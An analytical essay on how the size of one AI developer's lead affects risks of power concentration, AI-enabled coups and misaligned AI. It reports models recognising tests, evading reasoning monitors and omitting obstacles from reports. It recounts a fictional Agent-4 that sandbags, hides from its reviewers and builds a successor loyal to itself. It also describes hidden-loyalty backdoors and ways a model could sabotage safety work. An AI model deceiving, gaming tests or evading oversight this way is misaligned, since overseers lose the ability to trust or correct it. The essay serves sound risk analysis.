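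### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

Bostrom compared the leading project's head start over the next project with the length of the takeoff, which is the time AI takes to go from human-level ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none will get overwhelmingly far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

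To see what lags are typical, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers competed over in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States. The lag was one month for the first crewed space flights and 60 months for the first missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. The lags between AI developers in 2026 were near the short end of that range.

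Even a short lead can be enough to concentrate power. In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months. After that the AI does most of it, and progress is so fast that the rest takes three months. The leader finishes at month 12, three months before the follower's AI starts doing most of its own improvement.

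In his review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson repeated doubts he had raised in 2008. He argued that better software might help a project write better software, but would help outsiders nearly as much. A project that kept its improvements secret would also give up revenue it needed to grow, though a company can avoid much of that loss by selling its previous model. His main point has held up fairly well, since several developers seem to have sped up together in 2026.

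In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power alone in 2026, so by the same arithmetic it would need to become about 200 times as productive. Paul Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to steal everyone else's, and a bigger budget doesn't solve that problem.

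### Taking over a government from inside

A small group would avoid that problem if it controlled the government that might otherwise confiscate its assets. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make this possible, even in an established democracy.

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. *These Parchment Barriers*, by Dean Ball, adds that governments need people who are willing to pay taxes. Ball runs a team at OpenAI that studies concentrated power, though he writes there in his own name. He thinks that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and that data centres could replace workers as a source of revenue, so rulers would no longer need most people's cooperation.

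Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could use this:

- **Replacing people with loyal AI.** A head of state or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. When the order for a coup comes, nobody is in a position to refuse it.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone senior at a developer secretly trains its AI to serve them. The systems pass their security tests, an army or a government puts them to work, and later they act for their secret master. If AI systems also build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.
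- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a developer or in a government are the only ones who can use AI that is better than any person at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

These depend on a lead over rival developers to very different degrees.

| Route | Does it need a lead over rivals? | What a larger lead would add |
|---|---|---|
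| Replacing people with loyal AI | No. The ruler needs control of the army and AI that is good enough to staff it | Little |
| Hidden loyalties | No, but it needs widespread use and weak testing | The leader may become the only supplier, and no outside AI may be good enough to check its systems |
| Exclusive access | Yes, unless all the developers withhold their best models | Nearly everything, because opponents have nothing comparable |

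Rival companies can't do much about a president who replaces the army with obedient machines, because an equally good model doesn't give them authority over the troops. Rivals do help against AI with hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier can't control all of them.

If two developers have equally capable models but keep the best ones to themselves, neither can overpower the other, but both have far better AI than courts, journalists and most officials. A close race therefore protects the public only if the second developer is willing to help.

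*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts any political or military authority. That seems too quick, because even a superintelligent planner would have to work through soldiers, machines or officials already in place. An army that already ran on AI would be much easier to take over in a week than today's army.

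None of this requires AI to go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes, said in September 2026 that even if companies succeeded in controlling superintelligent AI, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". (A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with the coup, which would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.)

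### How long it takes to turn a lead into power

To overpower rivals from outside, a leader has to convert its better AI into military, economic or political control before they catch up, which means within the calendar lag.

Automated research speeds up only part of the work of turning a lead into power. Suppose a plan takes a year of research at the old pace and then a year of building. A leader whose research is ten times as fast finishes the research in about five weeks but still has to build for a year, so the plan takes over 13 months. Even with research a hundred times as fast, it would take more than a year. Rivals six to eight months behind, as in the earlier examples, would reach the leader's starting level before the building was done. A plan that needed the same research but only software would take about five weeks at the tenfold speed.

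Hacking is the clearest case of a plan that needs only software. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026) argues that defenders need a model at least as good as the attacker's. A leader several years ahead could therefore break into systems that nobody else could secure. It could steal money and secrets, or extend its lead by corrupting its rivals' training runs.

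Rivals' progress might not end this advantage either. After eight months, a rival could find the flaws that the leader's old model had found, but by then the leader would have a much better model that could find others. In hacking, the gap in capability therefore matters more than how many months behind the rivals are. But an attacker who broke into a country's computers would not necessarily control the country. Officials could disconnect machines, arrest people and cut the power to a data centre, provided they knew who was attacking them.

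Persuasion and planning can also be done in software, and an AI could write to every voter or advise every lobbyist within days. Gaining power this way would take longer, because elections have fixed dates and laws need votes. The leading developer could move faster where a few people make the decision, for example by persuading a president to give it a contract or protect it from regulators. Those people might need little persuading if they already wanted more power.

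*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economic route that falls between software and factories. A leader could buy up assets that others still undervalued, such as rare earth minerals, materials for making chips and good sites for power stations. It could sign the contracts in weeks, even though digging a mine takes years. The leader would keep these assets after its rivals caught up in AI, so a temporary lead could become a lasting one. However, courts and governments could cancel the contracts once they saw what was happening.

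*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the view that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. AI could design a better drone in days, but manufacturing thousands of them would take longer, even with the money ready, as it was for Anthropic's Google chips. A country that already had large drone factories could switch them to a new design much sooner, so the same lead in AI would be worth more to it.

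Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to world domination, since a country that can retaliate can't easily be conquered. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists what a disarming attack would need: ways to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, more precise missiles, and defences against the missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks such an attack becomes feasible if AI makes large space infrastructure far cheaper and speeds up military research. The attacker would still have to launch satellites and build interceptors.

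Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to stop a country from retaliating. AI-guided strikes can't destroy a command bunker 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed. However, an attacker can't test a cyberattack on the real target, so it is nearly impossible to be confident that it will work. They also argue that an attack that is 95% effective leaves the stakes much the same. For example, destroying 95% of 600 warheads would leave the victim with 30.

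A lead of six to eight months would probably be long enough for large-scale hacking, theft and political manipulation, even against well-defended targets if those months amounted to several years of progress. It would be too short to build a new army or make nuclear retaliation impossible. A lead of two or three years would also give the leader time to build the necessary factories. These are judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and even with the shorter lead, the leader might find a weapon that needs little manufacturing.

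The United States had a nuclear monopoly for about four years and did not take over the world, which suggests that a large military lead can be hard to turn into dominance. In Grace's reading group, one participant thought the country could have done so by bombing Soviet cities while it quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group within it would have found it hard. Automated armies could make it easier for such a group.

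### If rivals stay close

When rivals follow closely, it is hard for one developer to overpower the others, but a few developers together might still hold most of the power. Noahpinion predicted that cybersecurity would strengthen Anthropic and OpenAI in particular, because attackers and defenders would both have to keep buying the best models. However, fast followers could drive down prices if progress slowed.

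Attempts to make AI safer can have a similar effect. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects that restricting access lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a commons where researchers outside those companies would share enough resources to compete, though this would require a great many chips.

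*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that corporations gain power through data and computing, and states through surveillance and automated government, with similar results for everyone else. It also claims that AI's compounding advantages systematically eliminate competition, but the record so far doesn't support this, since rivals kept matching OpenAI's best models within about three months. The stronger worry is that several healthy competitors could all sell to the same small group of people.

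Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (2026), point out that governments increasingly act through systems that private companies build. A ministry that uses AI to decide who gets a visa or whom to investigate depends on its supplier, even if there are three others. The companies gain influence over the state, and the state can act with fewer officials. Either side could abuse this even if no one is far ahead in AI.

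*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow, and that a convincing account has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. For a powerful company, these include action by courts, regulators, chip suppliers and competitors. A head of state with a loyal automated army could ignore most of them, including competitors, because the army could occupy their data centres.

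Some people see rivals as the main protection. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (September 2026), the economist Kaushik Basu pointed out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them. Restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union, and later a few other countries, had the bomb too, and he thinks the same may be true of AI. The comparison supports part of the case, because a rival with similar AI can defend its networks, expose an attack or retaliate. But nuclear rivals protected countries from one another without protecting people from their own governments, and Soviet citizens were no freer once their government had the bomb.

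Kokotajlo's 2019 AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes the related view that weaker projects would form coalitions against a frontrunner. They might, if they noticed in time and trusted each other. Followers slightly behind could make up for their weaker models by pooling chips. If the leader were six years of progress ahead, pooling might not be enough, so coalitions work best when the lead is small, which is also when they are least needed.

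A close race also makes states more willing to centralise. A government that fears losing by a few months has reason to bring its best researchers and chips into one project, keep the work secret and cut back on outside review. Each step leaves fewer people who could object if the project were misused. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as human-level AI gets closer. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that access to computing power may come to depend more on governments' strategic interests than on markets. If so, two closely matched countries could limit each other's power abroad while power became more concentrated inside both.

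Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions of people would not be balanced either. One company holding a narrow lead over another would only partly meet his standard, and two states with automated armies would not meet it at all.

### A lead between companies and a lead between countries

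A company that leads its rivals is still subject to a government, which can tax it, regulate it or take it over. To gain lasting power, the company has to persuade the government, capture it or act before it notices. If a country leads, other countries can only bargain with it, threaten it or fight it, because there is no higher authority to restrain it.

The lead between companies and the lead between countries can change independently. If OpenAI and Anthropic stayed weeks apart under automated research while Chinese developers stayed months behind, no American company would dominate the others, but the American government could gain a large advantage over China by directing all the American companies.

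A lead between countries is also more likely to last long enough to build factories and weapons. In the earlier example, a follower with a fifth as many chips and nothing to copy fell almost ten months further behind each year. If it started eight months behind, it would be two years behind after about 20 months. The leading country would already have an army, an arms industry and a treasury, which an AI company lacks. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, claims that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage. That claim is much more plausible for a country with a two-year lead than for a company with a two-month lead.

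A larger lead could raise the risk of war before it gave anyone control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might have reason to use force while it still could.

These governments fear that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". The paper examines ways to reassure them, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for a model's behaviour, and limiting who in the American government may use the strongest systems and how. Foreign governments would want proof that Washington was keeping to these limits. Americans would have reason to want it too, because officials with sole use of an AI that could overpower a foreign state could also turn it on Congress.

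## How would the size of the lead change the risk from misaligned AI?

A small group can use AI to take power only if the AI does what they want, but misaligned AI is dangerous whoever owns it. A large lead could lower this risk by giving the developer time to find and fix faults in its systems. It could also raise the risk, because if the developer misses a fault, everyone else may lack a system good enough to find it or to resist the faulty system.

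### What a leader could do with spare time

Slack is the time a leader can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Anthropic has described one way to use it, in which staff audit a model at several points during its development, using many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as they need to and try again. If the same fault keeps coming back, they change the plan. Suppose each round takes six weeks. A developer with a year's lead would have time for eight rounds, but one with a three-month lead would have time for only two, which is hardly enough to learn that a fault keeps coming back.

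The amount of slack also depends on who is willing to slow down. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends one plan for dealing with superintelligent AI and compares it with four others. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists all five.

| Plan | What happens | Where the time for safety comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | The United States and China agree to slow down | The agreement, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the scenario |
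| B | The leading country sabotages rival projects | The delay it causes them |
| C | The leading developer "burns the lead" | Its own lead |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Almost nowhere |
| S | Everyone stops | The shutdown, for as long as it holds |

The size of the lead matters most in Plan C, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen worked out in a rough draft that *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that the leading company will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, and that a rival would overtake it within one to twelve months. Under the plan, the company would keep improving its AI until it can do both AI research and safety research by itself, then stop and spend most of its lead on making that AI trustworthy.

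They recommend pausing this late because better AI does more safety work in a month. After the pause, the company hands the management of further development to its AI systems, which can work much faster than people. It has to save some of its lead for this stage, because those systems will also need time to build their successors carefully. A developer with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time left at the end.

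Even if the company does all this, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", according to the summary. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore seem to think a lead of up to a year reduces the risk but doesn't make it small.

Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives similar advice to a fictional developer called Magma. Until AI makes software research more than about three times as fast, Magma should improve its models aggressively and devote most of its safety effort to preparation, such as extreme security. In both plans, the careful developer races first to build a lead it can use later. If its rivals speed up in response, it may never get that lead.

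### How long the spare time lasts

A leader's slack, meaning how long it can pause before a rival catches up, depends on its lead in calendar time. A wide capability gap does not add to it. A leader three months ahead and moving at ten times the old pace is ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. But if it stops, a rival following the same path catches up in three months.

A rival that depends on copying takes longer to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. In the earlier example of a leader at ten times the old pace, a follower that hadn't sped up its own research ended up eight months behind. By the same equation, it would need about 20 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If its own research had sped up fivefold, it would be four months behind and would need six months to catch up.

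Greenblatt and Larsen similarly argue that if most Chinese progress came from leaked American models and methods, the United States could slow down early and lose almost none of its lead, because China would slow down too.

A lot of research can also get done in a few months if AI does the work. If safety research went ten times as fast as before, a three-month pause would allow two and a half years' worth of it. If it went only twice as fast, the same pause would allow six months' worth, and the leader would need to pause for 15 months to get two and a half years' worth. So when AI research is moving fast, the value of having time to pause depends on how much automation speeds up safety research.

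### Does safety research speed up as much?

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the test's problems during training, so the scores exaggerate the gain. Still, an automated researcher can run such a test thousands of times and keep whatever raises the score. Alignment research mostly lacks such tests, because it is hard to score whether a system is honest or would let people correct it.

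A model can also recognise a test and behave better during it. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, it found internal signs that the model recognised it was in a test in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing those internal signals made the model misbehave somewhat more. So an automated researcher that tried thousands of changes and kept the ones with the best alignment scores might end up with a model better at recognising tests.

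OpenAI's newer models show the same problem. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Such omissions matter a great deal in a research assistant, because people will use its reports to decide what to do next.

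AI can already do some alignment research. Lermen cites a 2026 paper by Wen and colleagues in which thousands of Anthropic agents proposed and tested ideas in parallel for weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. But this problem is unusually easy to automate, because an experimenter can compare the strong model's answers with the correct ones. Nobody can check in the same way what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

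There is little direct evidence on whether safety research is keeping up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams', and recommend that companies track the difference, for example through staff surveys. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but no comparable estimate exists for safety. Lermen has good reasons to expect safety to fall behind, but he has not measured the difference.

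Extra time might not help even if safety research sped up. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, thinks that people using AI to work on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, and that the right conclusion may be to give up on building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If so, extra time would be useful mainly as a chance to find this out and stop.

### Why a leader might not stop

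*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. At that pace, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, could not distinguish honest statements from ones that only looked honest. The safety team notices that adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. The team wants to shelve it and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could give China the lead.

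In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick changes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and things turn out well. thezvi describes this ending as a "hail mary pass", included to show that success is possible in theory.

DeepCent is two months behind in both of the scenario's endings, so the size of the lead doesn't determine the choice. But a larger lead would have weakened the main argument for continuing, which might have been enough to change a 6–4 vote. The scenario is fiction, so it can illustrate how such a decision might go wrong but is not evidence of how often it would.

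A real leader would have other reasons to keep going. It may not know how much slack it has, because rivals also keep their best models to themselves. Pausing gives up more progress when research is fast. A company that got ahead by moving fast may have the wrong staff and habits for slowing down.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to improve their models too quickly and to pass the point where they ought to stop. They also discuss a leader that stops altogether, lets a rival overtake it and gives its safety methods to whoever goes on to build more powerful AI, but they doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, for between 11 days and six weeks or more, so leaders will sometimes give up some of their lead. Neither has given up the several months that Plan C may call for.

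A leader that does pause still protects only its own systems. If safe methods add little delay or expense, it can share them with its rivals, who will probably use them. If they add a lot, rivals in an intense race may refuse them, and the first misaligned superintelligence could come from a follower a few months later. To prevent that, the leader would have to stay ahead, sabotage its rivals, or persuade governments to restrict them.

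### When nobody can check the leader

Automated AI researchers would produce far more work than people could read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second, would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, the share they could read would fall to about one part in a million after four years.

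People would have to rely on AI to read and summarise the output, so they would need an AI they could trust before they could check the others. Lermen points out that building a trustworthy overseer is itself an alignment problem.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, describes how a model might alter the code that runs a safety test, produce bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each of these actions could look like ordinary work and, if it got past automated and human review, could weaken the safety measures for later models. With automated research, a developer might build several generations of models on the compromised work before anyone noticed.

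A developer could build a misaligned AI with or without a lead, but a large lead makes the risk worse because outsiders have no comparable system. A rival with a model about as good could repeat an experiment and get a different answer, or find a flaw that the leader's model had hidden. Rivals several years of progress behind could not do this reliably, and their defences would be weak if the leader's AI escaped and began breaking into other networks.

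Automation could also make checking easier. Chan and colleagues compare how much oversight AI research needs with how much it gets, and list ways the gap could shrink. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human researchers would not accept. If agents do the routine work, people also have more time for review. But a company could use that time to go faster instead, and it might employ fewer reviewers.

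A leader can also use its previous models to check its newest one. When no rival is close, these are the best checkers available, but they lag further behind the newest model as progress speeds up. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 review every line of Agent-4's code, but Agent-4 is much smarter and hides what it is doing.

### Four developers instead of one

If rivals follow closely, more systems could be misaligned, but more people and systems could also notice the misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 10% chance of building a seriously misaligned AI. With four developers whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

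But developers train similar neural networks, hire one another's staff and rely on similar tests, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the middle column below, there is a 5% chance of a flaw that all four share, and the rest of each developer's 10% risk is independent.

| Chance that | Independent | Half the risk shared | Same methods and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of the four is misaligned | 34% | 23% | 10% |
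| all four are misaligned | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |

When developers share more methods, a failure is less likely, but it would affect all their systems and leave no aligned one to help. Four developers whose systems have identical flaws are therefore no safer than one leader.

Whether four independent developers are more dangerous than a single leader depends on whether the others could contain one developer's failure. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, four developers are more than three times as dangerous as one. If the other developers' systems can detect the misaligned system and shut it out, four could be much safer. On these numbers, the risks are equal if the others contain about 71% of failures.

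But a close race would probably also change the 10%. Suppose a leader uses its slack well and cuts its risk to 5%, while four developers racing without slack each face 20%. The chance that at least one of the four fails is 59%, and the others would have to contain more than nine in ten of those failures to bring the risk down to 5%. A leader that wasted its slack would not have this advantage.

The risk also depends on how followers keep up. A follower that trains on the leader's answers may also copy its faults, which moves the risk towards the right-hand column. One that makes its own discoveries is more independent and would be a better check on the leader.

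In July 2026, Kokotajlo argued for letting companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He also wanted developers to publish their training methods, model designs and alignment techniques, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and hidden biases. Publication would speed up safety research, but it would also make developers' methods more alike, and so more likely to share the same flaws.

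Outsiders can expose a model's failures only if they have enough evidence about it. A rival that can test only a competitor's public model won't find a fault in the newer one the competitor uses for research. Having rivals close behind protects people much better when developers share evidence about their internal systems than when they keep it secret.

### Fast progress without a leader

If every developer automates at about the same time, progress could be very fast with nobody far ahead. Suppose all of them move at ten times the old pace and the closest rival is one month behind. During six weeks of audits, a developer that kept going would make about as much progress as it used to make in 14 months. If the leader stopped for the audits, the rival would overtake it before they ended.

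If AI progress were ten times faster, the risk from misalignment would rise because developers would have less time to study each generation before building the next. The risk that one company would dominate the rest would rise much less. A one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at the earlier pace, which could matter in hacking, but a month is very little time to turn that lead into control of anything else.

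An agreement to slow down could give developers time without any of them needing a lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for one or two six-week rounds of audits between generations. Plan A would give far more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A reflects the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Such a slowdown could also make a later race faster. Tom Davidson worries about "dry tinder", according to thezvi. If developers stockpile chips while an agreement limits their use, progress could jump as soon as the agreement fails, and the developer with the most chips could quickly take a large lead. *AI 2040* proposes making the new chips easy to destroy if the deal breaks down, for example with kill switches that the rival country controls. Each government would have to trust the other not to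 use the switches early.
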